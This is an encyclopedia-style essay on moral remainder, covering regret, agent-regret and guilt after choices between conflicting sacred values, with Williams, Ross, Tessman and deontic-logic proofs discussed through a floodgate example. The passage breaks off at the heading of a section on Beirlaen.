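# Moral remainder: regret and repair after choosing between conflicting sacred values

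## What can be left over after a justified choice

In moral philosophy, a *moral remainder*, which some writers call *moral residue*, is what is left over when a person rightly gives up one thing that morality requires in order to do another. Since the 1960s philosophers have argued about what the remainder consists of, whether it means that the person did wrong after all, and what she owes to those who lost by her choice. These questions are hardest when people hold both things sacred, because then nobody can say that keeping one simply made up for losing the other.

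Suppose an official runs the flood defences on a river, and a burial ground lies below one of her gates. Some years ago, when engineers were considering using the land, she promised the community whose dead lie there that she would keep the water off it. The promise was sincere and reasonable. Then a flood larger than anyone had planned for is about to break the levee above a town. There is no time to evacuate, and only opening the gate will lower the river. She opens it, and the town survives, but the water scours out the burial ground and no one will ever recover what was in it.

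Assuming she chose rightly, three things might still be left over. The first is a lost value, because the burial ground mattered and no longer exists. The second is an unmet claim, because the community had her word and did not get what she promised. The third is a warranted feeling, meaning whatever pain she has good reason to feel the next morning, rather than pain caused by exhaustion alone. Writers on the subject use "remainder" and "residue" for more than one of these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, the residues range from guilt and remorse to the belief that one ought to apologise or compensate somebody.

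One can occur without another. If the graves had belonged to a long-vanished people and the official had promised nobody anything, the loss would be just as complete, but nobody could hold a broken promise against her. If a man misses dinner with a friend because he stopped to help at an accident, and the friend was glad of the free evening, the friend's claim went unmet but nobody lost anything.

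A philosopher can accept one sort of remainder and deny another. Someone who judges acts only by their results will grant that the burial ground was worth having, but may think that breaking the promise matters only because of its effects. A claim also doesn't automatically give rise to a feeling. Fives (2024) makes this point against the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, arguing that even if a moral obligation can enter into a real conflict, we still need to explain why anyone should regret not acting on the reason that lost.

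### Conflicts, dilemmas and sacred values

In a *moral conflict*, an agent has moral reason to do each of two things but cannot do both. A *moral dilemma* is a moral conflict in which neither requirement overrides the other, so the agent does wrong whatever she does. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, uses the term more loosely for any situation where an agent's obligations conflict, and in everyday speech it covers any hard choice. The strict sense is worth keeping because much of the dispute is about whether the losing requirement was really overridden.

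The usual example of a conflict that is not a dilemma comes from Plato. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, and the friend, now out of his mind, wants it back. One ought to return what one borrows and one ought to protect people from harm, but here protecting people plainly comes first, and the borrower can return the weapon once his friend has recovered. The official at the floodgate is in much the same position, except that she will have no later chance to put things right. Saving the town overrides her promise, so she faces a conflict but not a dilemma. If anything is left over in her case, then a remainder can arise without a dilemma.

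A *sacred value*, or *protected value*, is one that people refuse in principle to trade for money or other ordinary goods. It need not be religious. Human life is such a value for nearly everyone, and the resting place of the dead is one for many. The definition describes an attitude and doesn't imply that people are right or wrong to hold it. The official made a *tragic trade-off*, a choice between two sacred values. If she had flooded the graves to save the cost of mending a road, she would have made a *taboo trade-off*, which sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run experiments on how people judge both kinds.

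### The standard cases

Philosophers often return to a few examples, two of them from Greek tragedy. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek troops to Troy, but he cannot do both. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, Antigone ought to bury her brother Polyneices and ought to obey Creon, the ruler of the city, who has forbidden the burial.

The third comes from Sartre (1946), who described a pupil who asked him for advice during the war. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he badly wanted to avenge him. His mother, at odds with a husband who leaned towards collaboration, lived only for her remaining son. Anything the pupil did for her would certainly help her, but if he set out to join the Free French, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre thought that the pupil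 was hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope but more debatable validity, and that no doctrine could tell him which to follow. He told the pupil that he was free and had to choose.

Readers disagree about what makes this case hard. The pupil may only lack information, and the duty to fight would prevail if he knew that he would make a difference to the war. One obligation would then override the other, but he couldn't tell which, and everyone agrees that this can happen. Or the two obligations may be equally weighty, so that no further fact would help, and only then would the case be a dilemma in the strict sense.

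In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. Her case is *symmetrical*: a single principle, that a mother should save her child, gives both children an equal claim on her. Agamemnon, Antigone, Sartre's pupil and the official, by contrast, each face a conflict between different values. Ranking principles from highest to lowest might in theory settle Antigone's conflict, but it can't settle Sophie's, because both children's claims rest on the same principle.

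Philosophers who deny that there are moral dilemmas hold that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, so she does no wrong by saving either. They compare her to a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people. Some find this less convincing for Sophie than for the swimmer, because both of the swimmer's options are good deeds, while each of Sophie's is something a mother must never do. Even if these philosophers are right, they have only established what she ought to do. Whether she has reason to feel guilt about the child who died remains open.

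If the official had also promised the same strip of land to the engineers as an overflow channel, she would have created the conflict herself. Some philosophers, including Alan Donagan, think that circumstances alone cannot put an innocent person in a dilemma, but allow that people can get themselves into one through their own wrongdoing. The case therefore has to include a promise that was reasonable when she made it, because otherwise her regret might simply be regret for having promised carelessly.

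### Regret, agent-regret and guilt

*Regret* is a painful wish that things had gone otherwise. It does not imply that one did wrong, or even had any part in what happened. A person can regret the fire that damaged her neighbour's house, and others would think less of her if she did not.

*Agent-regret* is Williams's term for the regret a person feels about what he himself did or caused, even without fault. Williams's example is a driver who has run over a child through no fault of his own. The driver's regret differs from a bystander's sorrow because it is about his own part in the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), it would be obtuse to tell the driver that he should not feel bad because it was not his fault, even if the remark were correct.

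*Guilt*, which here includes remorse, is a painful feeling that contains the belief that one has done wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of moral dilemmas, this belief separates guilt from regret. Both feelings can be mild or overwhelming, so intensity does not distinguish them. In Edmund Santurri's example, an army medic must amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she inflicts, but she will be justified in not believing that she did wrong.

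The official can have every reason for regret, or for agent-regret, without having done anything wrong. But on the view that Nair reports, guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have done otherwise. If that view is right and the official has reason to feel guilty, then she ought to have left the gate shut, and her choice was not as free of fault as the case presented it. Anyone who holds both that she acted rightly and that guilt is fitting has to reject that view of guilt.

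### What philosophers assumed before 1965

Until about 1965, most moral philosophers, including ones as different as Kant, Mill and Ross, took it for granted that a sound theory leaves no genuine dilemmas. One reason was that if a theory requires someone to do each of two incompatible things, she cannot use it to decide between them. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams argued from the regret people feel after such choices that the "ought" they did not act on had applied all along.

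Kant, in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, called a collision of duties "entirely inconceivable". A duty is a necessary action, he reasoned, and two opposite rules cannot both be necessary at the same time, so if following one is a duty, following the other is contrary to duty. He did allow that *grounds* of obligation, considerations that may or may not suffice to bind the agent, can collide, and that the stronger ground then prevails. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, also finds no room for genuine dilemmas in Kant, but he holds that the defeated ground comes from a valid argument which the agent correctly judges to apply. On this account, the official had a good argument for keeping the gate shut but no obligation to do so, and it is hard to see what unmet obligation the community could complain of.

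John Stuart Mill admitted that every moral system runs into cases of conflicting obligation. He thought utilitarians could settle these conflicts by using utility as a common standard, which people who believed in several independent moral laws lacked.

### Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross believed in several independent moral principles, with no higher principle to settle conflicts between them. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He clearly should break it. G. E. Moore would say this is because breaking it produces more good, but Ross thought that was the wrong reason. In his test case, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing, and all else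 is equal. On Moore's theory, one ought to break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

Ross's alternative was the *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a morally significant feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it had no other morally significant features. Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Whether an act is the agent's duty proper depends on all of its morally significant features. Ross compared this to the way gravity tends to move a body in one direction, while the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

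The Latin name "prima facie" misleads, as Ross himself complained, because it suggests a first impression that closer study might dispel. He meant an objective feature of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) credits his innovation with avoiding cases in which obligations conflict and the agent cannot help doing wrong. Two prima facie duties can conflict without the agent failing in any duty proper. But Ross told the agent to study the situation until she judges one duty more incumbent than any other, and Sophie could study hers forever without reaching that judgment. To cover her case, he would need something like a duty to save one child or the other.

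The method works well enough in the floodgate case. Fidelity and the duty not to injure others, which Ross held to be more stringent than beneficence, both weigh against opening the gate, but a whole town's survival outweighs them. Ross would have denied that the official could be certain of this, since he thought that judgements about particular acts are never more than probable opinion and that whoever acts on them takes "a moral risk".

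Ross is important for the later debate because of a remark about what happens after such a choice. When we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, he wrote, we do not for a moment stop recognising the prima facie duty to keep it. We feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and we recognise a duty to make it up somehow to the promisee. A defeated duty can therefore still have moral force. Compunction is hard to classify. It is more than plain regret because it concerns one's own conduct, but Ross seems to have meant something short of guilt, since he set aside repentance. It is probably closest to agent-regret.

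The duty of reparation is also hard to apply here, because Ross described its source in two ways. His list of duties bases it on "a previous wrongful act", and the official committed none, so she would owe the community no reparation. A few pages later, he says the duty arises from inflicting injuries on others. She did injure the community, so on this description she may owe it a great deal.

Most of the later disputes come from that short passage. Is compunction enough, or does the official have reason to feel guilty? If she does, has she done something wrong that she could not have avoided? Did her promise lapse when the river rose, or does it still bind her in some reduced form? Does she owe the community an apology, an explanation or a new burial ground, or would these only be decent things to offer? She may also have something to regret only because lives and graves are different kinds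 of value. If so, an agent who places every option on a single scale might choose just as well but miss something real. Experiments can show how people judge those who make tragic trade-offs. If an AI system controlled the gate, its designers would have to decide whether it should keep a record of the promise it overrode, and what it should do with that record after the flood.

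## The argument from regret to unavoidable wrongdoing

Williams opened "Ethical Consistency" by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves at nine and that it leaves at the same time as her brother's. Then she learns that her brother's leaves at ten. She cannot go on believing both things, and the discovery gives her a reason to doubt each of them. If she checks the timetable and finds that hers does leave at nine, she gives up the other belief as false, and the conflict is over.

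Desires work differently. Suppose she wants to spend her one free week at the sea and also wants to spend it with a friend in the mountains. Finding out that she can't do both doesn't make her want either one less. If she goes to the mountains, her wish for the sea may come back as regret at missing it, even if she would make the same choice again.

Williams thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. When an agent cannot do both of the things she ought to do, this doesn't show that one of the "oughts" was a mistake, and the one she doesn't act on can persist as regret. In a passage that Fives quotes, Williams complained that his opponents "eliminate from the scene the 'ought' that is not acted upon". If that "ought" never applied, she has nothing to regret and was wrong to think that she faced a conflict. Williams also denied that such regret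 was only a lingering worry about having chosen badly, since his Agamemnon lies awake after killing his daughter because he is certain about what he has done, not because he doubts his choice.

Williams knew that some readers would find this too psychological. Philosophers had recently rejected emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express feelings, and he thought they had overreacted by treating emotions as philosophically uninteresting. In his view, what a man feels in various circumstances has a good deal to do with whether he is an admirable human being. So he looked for an account of obligation on which a decent person's regret would make sense.

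The contrast with belief is fairly secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in a later paper that rational people have to regard conflicts between beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but need not regard ethical conflicts that way. Even Sussman, who defends much of the moral theory that Williams attacked, accepts a similar contrast. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* holds that a rational person can be reluctant to do something she is certain she must do, but not to believe something because of contrary evidence that she considers far too weak to matter.

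But the comparison doesn't show that anyone acted wrongly, since the woman who misses the sea made no mistake in going to the mountains. To infer wrongdoing from a feeling, a philosopher needs a feeling that is appropriate only after wrongdoing, and the obvious candidate is guilt.

### From guilt to wrongdoing

Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the stronger argument in steps that he takes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Cholbi writes of "self-reproach", which covers several feelings. With guilt in its place, the argument runs:

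1. An agent seems to be under two moral requirements, one to do A and one to do B. She can do either but not both.
2. Whichever she does, she will feel guilt, and her guilt will be appropriate.
3. Guilt is appropriate only if the agent has done wrong.
4. Therefore, whichever she does, she does wrong.

Terrance McConnell, one of the argument's main critics, pointed out that anyone who uses it is committed to four claims about the agent's feelings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

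- when she acts, she feels remorse or guilt;
- this feeling is appropriate;
- if she had acted on the other requirement, she would also have felt remorse or guilt;
- in that case the feeling would have been equally appropriate.

The argument depends on whether guilt would be appropriate. Whether the agent actually feels guilty carries little weight by itself. In Aeschylus, Agamemnon kills his daughter in a frenzy in which he could dare anything. If he felt no guilt at that moment, nobody would take this as a sign that he had done nothing wrong.

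Sophie fits all four conditions well, since she would have had just as much reason for guilt whichever child she chose. The official at the floodgate does not fit them all, because she would have had far more reason for guilt if she had made the wrong choice, keeping her promise and letting the town drown. A defender could drop the word "equally" to include her case. He would then have to say that she did wrong by opening the gate even though saving the town overrode her promise, which means a person can do wrong by doing what she ought to do.

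How troubling that is depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses the word for an act that is an appropriate ground for recrimination, condemnation, blame or guilt, and observes that the less "wrong" implies, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. Nearly everyone can agree that the official did wrong if that only means she left a requirement unmet, but few will agree that the community may rightly condemn her, so the argument from regret has to be strong to show that.

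### Whether regret is enough

The first objection is that the feeling may only be regret. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argued that regret is appropriate whenever some good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have avoided it. An agent with only bad options ought to take the least bad one. McConnell thought she can't reasonably regret doing the most rational thing, but she can regret living in a world where such cases arise. Santurri's medic has this kind of regret.

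A defender of dilemmas might answer that these agents feel remorse and not merely regret. McConnell replies that remorse is appropriate only for someone who believes she has done wrong. Saying that the agent *should* feel remorse therefore assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Earl Conee made the same objection in 1982.

This is a good reply to the argument, but it doesn't show that guilt would be inappropriate. Someone who already believes that Sophie faced a dilemma can consistently say that she should feel guilt, and someone who doesn't can say that she should feel regret. Both sides agree that she should feel something terrible, so that agreement doesn't support either view.

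McConnell's description of regret also leaves out the official's own part in what happened. Even someone who reads about the burial ground in a newspaper can regret living in a world where floods force such choices on people. The official regrets what she herself did to people she had made a promise to.

*How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, goes further than McConnell and argues that a truly admirable agent would feel no guilt, remorse or regret after a dilemma, because he would see that his moral role in what happened was marginal, even if his causal role was not. That may be the right thing to tell Sophie, since the guard did the wrong that matters. It is much less convincing for the official, who made the promise herself and then decided to break it.

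McConnell also cited people's reactions as evidence against genuine dilemmas. Sartre's pupil asked for advice. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, the novice nun Isabella can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the judge, and McConnell thinks it would be reasonable for her to seek advice too. If either of them were in a genuine dilemma, an adviser could only tell them that they ought to do each of two incompatible things, which they already believed. People also ask themselves afterwards whether they did the right thing. If they had been in a dilemma, the answer would be obvious, because they would have failed to do something they ought to have done whichever option they chose.

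McConnell anticipated that a defender might say people have good reason to ask for advice because they never know for certain whether a dilemma is genuine. He answered that anyone who says this must treat every dilemma as merely apparent, and then has no grounds for thinking that any is genuine. This doesn't seem to follow, since a doctor can have good grounds for thinking that a patient is incurable and still want a second opinion. Doubt also explains only some of what people feel. The official is sure that she had to open the gate, and Williams's Agamemnon was sure of his reasons for the sacrifice.

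### The lorry driver

A second objection is that someone who has done nothing wrong can appropriately feel something very like guilt. If so, premise 3 is false of that feeling, and the feeling cannot be used to prove wrongdoing. The best-known example is the driver in Williams's own later essay "Moral Luck".

A sober, attentive lorry driver with well-maintained brakes is driving at a safe speed when a child runs out in front of him, and he kills the child. His agent-regret will make him want to do something himself, such as apologise or try to make amends. As Sussman explains the view, a payment from a common insurance fund could not replace the driver's own efforts. Other people will tell him that he has nothing to apologise for, but they would think something was badly wrong with him if he had already decided that for himself.

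Williams wrote that "it would be a kind of insanity never to experience sentiments of this kind". He thought people could escape them only by detaching themselves entirely from everything they did unintentionally, and that they could not do this and remain recognisable as agents.

Sussman finds this puzzling because the driver and the bystanders have the same beliefs about the accident, and they all know he was not at fault. If it would be wrong for them to blame him, why should he do something so close to blaming himself?

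Sussman first considers ways to explain the feeling without accepting that it is rational. People tend to excuse themselves, so a decent driver may suspect that he was at fault even though he can't see how. He may also think that failing to make an apology he owes is much worse than making an unnecessary one. And the parents may need someone to blame for a while, because there is nothing else they can do with their grief. On these explanations, agent-regret is a mistake, but one we would expect from a modest and considerate person, and we would distrust a driver who never made it.

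In the end Sussman defends the feeling as rational by appealing to what he calls blameless antagonism. While the lorry is heading for the child, its driver is an innocent threat. Another motorist who saw this might be entitled to ram the lorry, although its driver has done nothing to deserve it. For a few seconds bad luck has made the driver and the child's family enemies. Afterwards they need a way to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies, and since no ritual exists for this, they borrow the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, expecting the parents to say that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to offering to pay for dinner with his much richer father when they both know his father will pay. The offer is sincere, because he would pay if his father let him.

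This explains why people who do good by accident feel no matching pride. They made no enemy by doing it, so they have nobody to make peace with. It also explains why the driver can eventually, and reasonably, forgive himself if the parents never answer him. But the account makes agent-regret depend heavily on other people. A driver who had nobody to make peace with, because his victim had no family, would presumably feel much the same.

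In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz argues that a person can regret causing a death without regretting the death itself. Many philosophers have assumed that the driver first regrets the child's death, then recognises that he caused it, and so comes to regret what he did. Wojtowicz thinks this is often true but not essential to agent-regret. He imagines a member of a firing squad who believes the convict deserves to die and yet regrets having killed him. Real firing squads often loaded one rifle with a blank so that each man could tell himself he had not fired a fatal shot. That practice would make no sense if the men could regret only the execution. In another of his examples, a driver accidentally runs over a man whose death he has often wished for. The driver is glad the man is dead but horrified to have killed him.

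If Wojtowicz is right, agent-regret can't simply be grief over a lost value. The official might come to believe that the burial ground was worth very little and still regret having flooded it. Her regret would not prove that she had done wrong either, since neither the rifleman nor the driver thinks he was at fault.

People can even want to be punished when they have done nothing wrong. The main example in Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* is a woman whom the journalist Alice Gregory called Patricia. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. She wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away, and grew impatient with friends who told her it was "just an accident". Wojtowicz asks us to assume that she was not at fault. He suggests that she wanted people to recognise that she had killed someone, and that punishment would have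 given her this recognition but also falsely marked her as a wrongdoer. For the same reason, he objects to the idea, which he finds in Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie, that a driver like this should accept the part of the "bad guy" for the family's sake. He says people need a way to treat her as a killer without treating her as a murderer.

Some explanations of guilt without wrongdoing are weaker than these. Some psychologists think that moral emotions are fast and automatic, which would explain why people feel guilty whenever they break a rule they normally keep. It would not show whether the guilt is appropriate. Others say that guilt is reasonable because it leads people to compensate those they have hurt, or to change the institutions that forced the choice on them. Cholbi objects that this only makes guilt useful. A false belief can be useful too, and premise 3 is about whether the person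 who feels guilty is right about what she did.

### Accidents and sacrifices

The lorry driver's case is still a poor model for the official's. Wojtowicz distinguishes accidents like the driver's from cases like Agamemnon's, where the agent chooses knowing that whatever he does will be lamentable. Wojtowicz expects his account to extend to these choices with some changes, but sets such cases aside because they raise further problems.

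The driver can say that he didn't mean to do it, but the official can't, since she knew what the water would do and turned the wheel anyway. Unlike him, she can say that she had to. He will wish that he had taken another road, while she may not wish that she had acted differently at all. Williams allowed for this, since he thought that agent-regret involves wishing that things had been otherwise, but not necessarily wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise. Most importantly, the driver took all the care that anyone could ask of him and broke no requirement, whereas the official did not keep her promise.

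Santurri's medic is a closer comparison to the official, because she acts deliberately and knows how much pain she will cause. But she causes it to the soldier whose life she is saving, and he will probably thank her. The official destroyed something that belonged to one group of people to save another. A defender of dilemmas can therefore say that neither the medic nor the driver is a fair comparison, and that a person does wrong precisely when she knowingly sacrifices one party's claim for someone else's sake.

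That may be true, but it is a new claim about sacrifice, and the official's feelings can't prove it. The argument from guilt does establish that a person who chose rightly can have good reason to feel pain about her own conduct, and would also have had reason to if she had chosen the other way. Neither the argument nor the objections to it settle whether she did wrong, but the objections show that anyone who thinks she did needs a reason besides how she feels.

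### Tessman on requirements that nothing offsets

In *Moral Failure*, Lisa Tessman (2016) divides moral requirements into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. A requirement is negotiable if it concerns a value that something else can replace or compensate for, and it lapses when a stronger requirement overrides it. For example, the requirement to meet a friend for lunch lapses when you have to help at an accident. Breaching a non-negotiable requirement imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. Tessman holds that such a requirement remains binding even when it is impossible to meet. The agent then recognizes both that she must meet it and that she can't, and she fails whatever she does.

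Tessman therefore rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can". She defends this by distinguishing between two things people want from morality: guidance about what to do and a way to assess what they have done. One requirement can override another when an agent is deciding what to do, but an agent who chooses the best of several awful options may still have failed. Tessman thinks that people who deny this become self-righteous about terrible acts. On her view, the official could have been right to open the gate and still have failed the community.

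Cholbi is not sure what it means for a requirement to be overridden only for the purpose of guiding action. Alan Donagan's work suggests another way to resist Tessman. He thought moral rules were absolute but contained tacit conditions that explained their apparent exceptions. If the official's promise tacitly excluded floods that would drown a town, she never broke it. The community might fairly ask why nobody mentioned this condition when she made the promise.

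It is harder to tell which requirements are non-negotiable. Tessman thinks that we recognise them by intuition, and that reasoning about them can itself be a kind of betrayal. On her view, a mother who calmly works out whether to give up her child has already done something unthinkable. Tessman connects this with Tetlock's research on sacred values, which people may refuse even to think about sacrificing. She admits that relying on intuition is dangerous, because intuitions can come from an oppressive ideology, and groups sometimes treat a value as sacred in a way that leads them to see outsiders as evil threats to it. But testing the value may violate it.

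Tessman is also a constructivist, meaning she thinks people create moral requirements through what they value and treat as authoritative. Moral requirements are then relative to communities, so if the community below the dam believes the resting place of its dead must not be traded for anything, that belief helps make it so for them. A philosopher who believes that moral facts are independent of what anyone values will want more evidence than a strong sense of "I must". To such a philosopher, Tessman relies on a feeling before the act instead of one after it, and the earlier feeling isn't obviously better evidence.

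According to a profile by Binghamton University, where she teaches, she regards anything Sophie does as an unavoidable wrong but thinks guilt is inappropriate, because Sophie had no correct action available. If so, she accepts the conclusion of the argument from guilt but rejects its second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among the argument's supporters, so the profile may simplify her view.

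### Hursthouse and Cholbi on agents who chose well

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse describes a loss that an agent can suffer without breaking a rule. She defines right action by what a virtuous person would characteristically do, and argues that in a tragic dilemma even a virtuous person must do something terrible. The virtuous person decides correctly and acts with great pain, where a callous person would feel little, and so does not act as a vicious person would. Hursthouse still hesitates to call the act right or good, although the *decision* was right, and thinks it will mar the agent's life from then on.

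This fits the official rather well. It lets her friends say that she decided as a good person would, without telling her that what she did was good. But it mainly describes what the choice has done to her. The people whose graves she flooded may feel that their complaint is about the promise, and that the damage to her life is not their concern.

Cholbi declines to say whether dilemmas exist. He borrows from Kant the notion of a *regulative ideal*, a principle that guides an inquiry although nobody knows it to be true. Scientists, for example, look for a unified account of nature without having proved that there is one. Similarly, Cholbi argues that people deliberating about what to do have to assume that there is an answer, so they proceed as if there were no dilemmas.

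Cholbi thinks his account explains self-reproach better than either side in the debate can. If Sophie was in a genuine dilemma, she was trapped, and it is hard to see why she should think badly of herself. She might even feel relieved that she could not have avoided doing wrong. If there was a right answer and she missed it, she failed at something extremely hard, and we don't expect mathematicians to reproach themselves for failing to prove Fermat's last theorem. For Cholbi, self-reproach comes from an ideal the agent has set for herself, and even the appearance of a dilemma reminds her that she may not live up to it. This reproach is rational rather than moral. Other people don't share her task of resolving the dilemma, so they should respond with sympathy and leave the verdict to her.

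Cholbi's account explains a real difference between how we judge ourselves and how we judge others, which few other accounts do. But it seems wrong about what we regret. The official is troubled by what she did to the community, not by the limits of practical reason, and if she apologises, she will apologise to them. Cholbi concedes something like this about Sophie, whose anguish, he says, comes largely from her own concerns.

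### Why regret a reason that lost?

Fives accepts Williams's claim that an "ought" can still apply when another overrides it, but objects that Williams never explained when this happens. It doesn't always happen. If a murderer comes to the door and only a lie will save his victim, the reason against lying is overridden and also stops applying, so someone who told that lie would have nothing to regret. Regret therefore isn't appropriate merely because one moral reason overrode another.

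To fill the gap, Fives distinguishes between defeating a reason and cancelling it. When a person ought, all things considered, to lie to somebody who deserves the truth, the reason against lying is defeated but still binding, and Fives thinks the liar should feel guilt. A promise to meet a friend also still binds someone who rightly stops to help at an accident, unless the friend has released him from it. Philosophers who say that defeat always cancels a reason usually argue that a set of binding reasons would otherwise be inconsistent. Fives follows Williams in replying that this argument depends on the agglomeration principle, which says that if someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. Williams rejected that principle.

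Fives gives no general test, but his examples have something in common. The murderer has no right to the truth, so the person who lies to him has let nobody down. The friend waiting at the restaurant still has a promise that only he could have given up. The same is true of the community below the dam, and nobody had time to ask them.

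## What becomes of the obligation that loses

If the promise still bound the official when she opened the gate, she ought to have kept the water off the burial ground and also ought to have saved the town. Two short proofs show that nobody can be in that position if certain principles about "ought" are true. Anyone who thinks the promise survived has to reject at least one of these principles, and which one they reject affects what they can say is left of the promise.

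The proofs use the notation of *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. OA means that the agent ought to do A. The sign ¬ means "not", so O¬A means that she ought not to do A. In the official's case, A is keeping the burial ground dry and B is saving the town.

OA and OB don't contradict each other, even if she can't do both. OA and O¬A aren't formally contradictory either, because the denial of OA is ¬OA, which means only that she has no obligation to do A. The rules behind the two obligations can also be consistent. In a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. "Keep your promises" and "save people from drowning" pass this test, because there could be a world in which keeping a promise never prevents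 anyone from saving a drowning person.

A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. She could always obey both rules if all clients were honest, but that doesn't help her when her own client has just committed perjury. Someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist needs further principles to show that a conflict like hers is impossible, and not merely unpleasant.

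### Two proofs that there are no dilemmas

The first proof needs two principles. *Deontic consistency*, OA → ¬O¬A, is the principle that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. The other, which logicians often call *inheritance*, is that whatever an obligatory act necessitates is obligatory too. In symbols it is □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ stands for physical necessity. C stands for "can". The proof then runs:

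1. OA. The official ought to keep the burial ground dry.
2. OB. She ought to save the town.
3. ¬C(A & B). She cannot do both.
4. □(A → B) → (OA → OB). This is inheritance.
5. □¬(B & A). It is physically impossible for her to do both (from 3).
6. □(B → ¬A). If she saves the town, she necessarily fails to keep the ground dry (from 5).
7. □(B → ¬A) → (OB → O¬A). This is inheritance applied to her case (from 4).
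8. OB → O¬A. If she ought to save the town, she ought not to keep the ground dry (from 6 and 7).
9. O¬A. She ought not to keep the ground dry (from 2 and 8).
10. OA and O¬A. She both ought and ought not to keep it dry (from 1 and 9).
11. ¬O¬A. It is not true that she ought not to keep it dry (from 1 and deontic consistency).

Lines 9 and 11 contradict each other. Deontic consistency is hard to give up because it follows from two principles that look almost like definitions: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and an act is permitted if and only if it is not forbidden.

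The second proof starts from the same three lines but uses the principle that "ought" implies "can" and the agglomeration principle:

1. OA.
2. OB.
3. ¬C(A & B).
4. OA → CA. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
5. (OA & OB) → O(A & B). If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
6. O(A & B) → C(A & B). If she ought to do both, she can do both (from 4).
7. OA & OB (from 1 and 2).
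8. O(A & B). She ought to keep the ground dry and save the town (from 5 and 7).
9. ¬O(A & B). It is not true that she ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

This time lines 8 and 9 contradict each other.

Both proofs are valid, but neither shows which of its assumptions is false. If O stood for one of Ross's prima facie duties, deontic consistency would plainly be false, since a single act can keep a promise and injure somebody. The proofs are therefore a problem only for someone who thinks the official had two duties proper.

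Philosophers have argued mostly about the second proof, perhaps because Williams discussed it in "Ethical Consistency". The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this odd, because the principles in the first proof are harder to doubt. None of the usual replies to the second proof applies to the first, so a defender of dilemmas needs an answer to both.

### Giving up agglomeration

Williams kept "ought implies can" and rejected agglomeration, as Bas van Fraassen did a few years later. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) quotes Williams's reason, which is that nobody who understands that she is in a conflict thinks she ought to do both things. She thinks she ought to do *each* of them, just as she can do each but not both. On this view the official's promise keeps its full force. She had two obligations, could have met either one, and left one unmet.

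Williams also thought that moral conflicts come from the facts and not from logic. Agamemnon seems to face a contradiction, since he ought to kill his daughter and ought not to. Williams redescribed this as two separate obligations, one to further the expedition and one to refrain from killing, which Agamemnon could have met if a goddess were not holding up the fleet.

This redescription doesn't avoid the flat contradiction if we accept inheritance, because if furthering the expedition requires the killing, then Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter after all. So someone who follows Williams will probably want to reject inheritance too, which is a common response to the first proof.

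Some reasons to doubt inheritance have nothing to do with dilemmas. Suppose the official ought to compensate the community for the flooding of its burial ground. She can't do that unless the burial ground has flooded. Inheritance then implies that it ought to have flooded, which is absurd. This is a version of the *Good Samaritan paradox*, in which the duty to help a man injured by robbers seems to imply that the robbers ought to have injured him.

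Another reason comes from a case of Michael Zimmerman's, which Nair (2021) discusses in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*. A man's former girlfriend invites him to her wedding. The best thing he could do is accept and behave himself, and the worst is to accept and misbehave. If he accepted, he could behave, but he wouldn't. On one standard form of consequentialism, a person ought to do whatever would turn out better than not doing it. Accepting and behaving passes this test, but simply accepting fails it, because he would then misbehave. So he ought to accept and behave, but it is not the case that he ought to accept.

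If we reject inheritance altogether, however, it no longer follows that the official ought to open the gate, even though she ought to save the town and opening the gate is the only way to save it. Someone deciding what to do needs that inference. The compensation example suggests a narrower restriction, that an obligation passes to the means of meeting it but not to the circumstances that gave rise to it. This would avoid the absurd conclusion, but the first proof would still work because opening the gate is a means.

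### Beirlaen's repair

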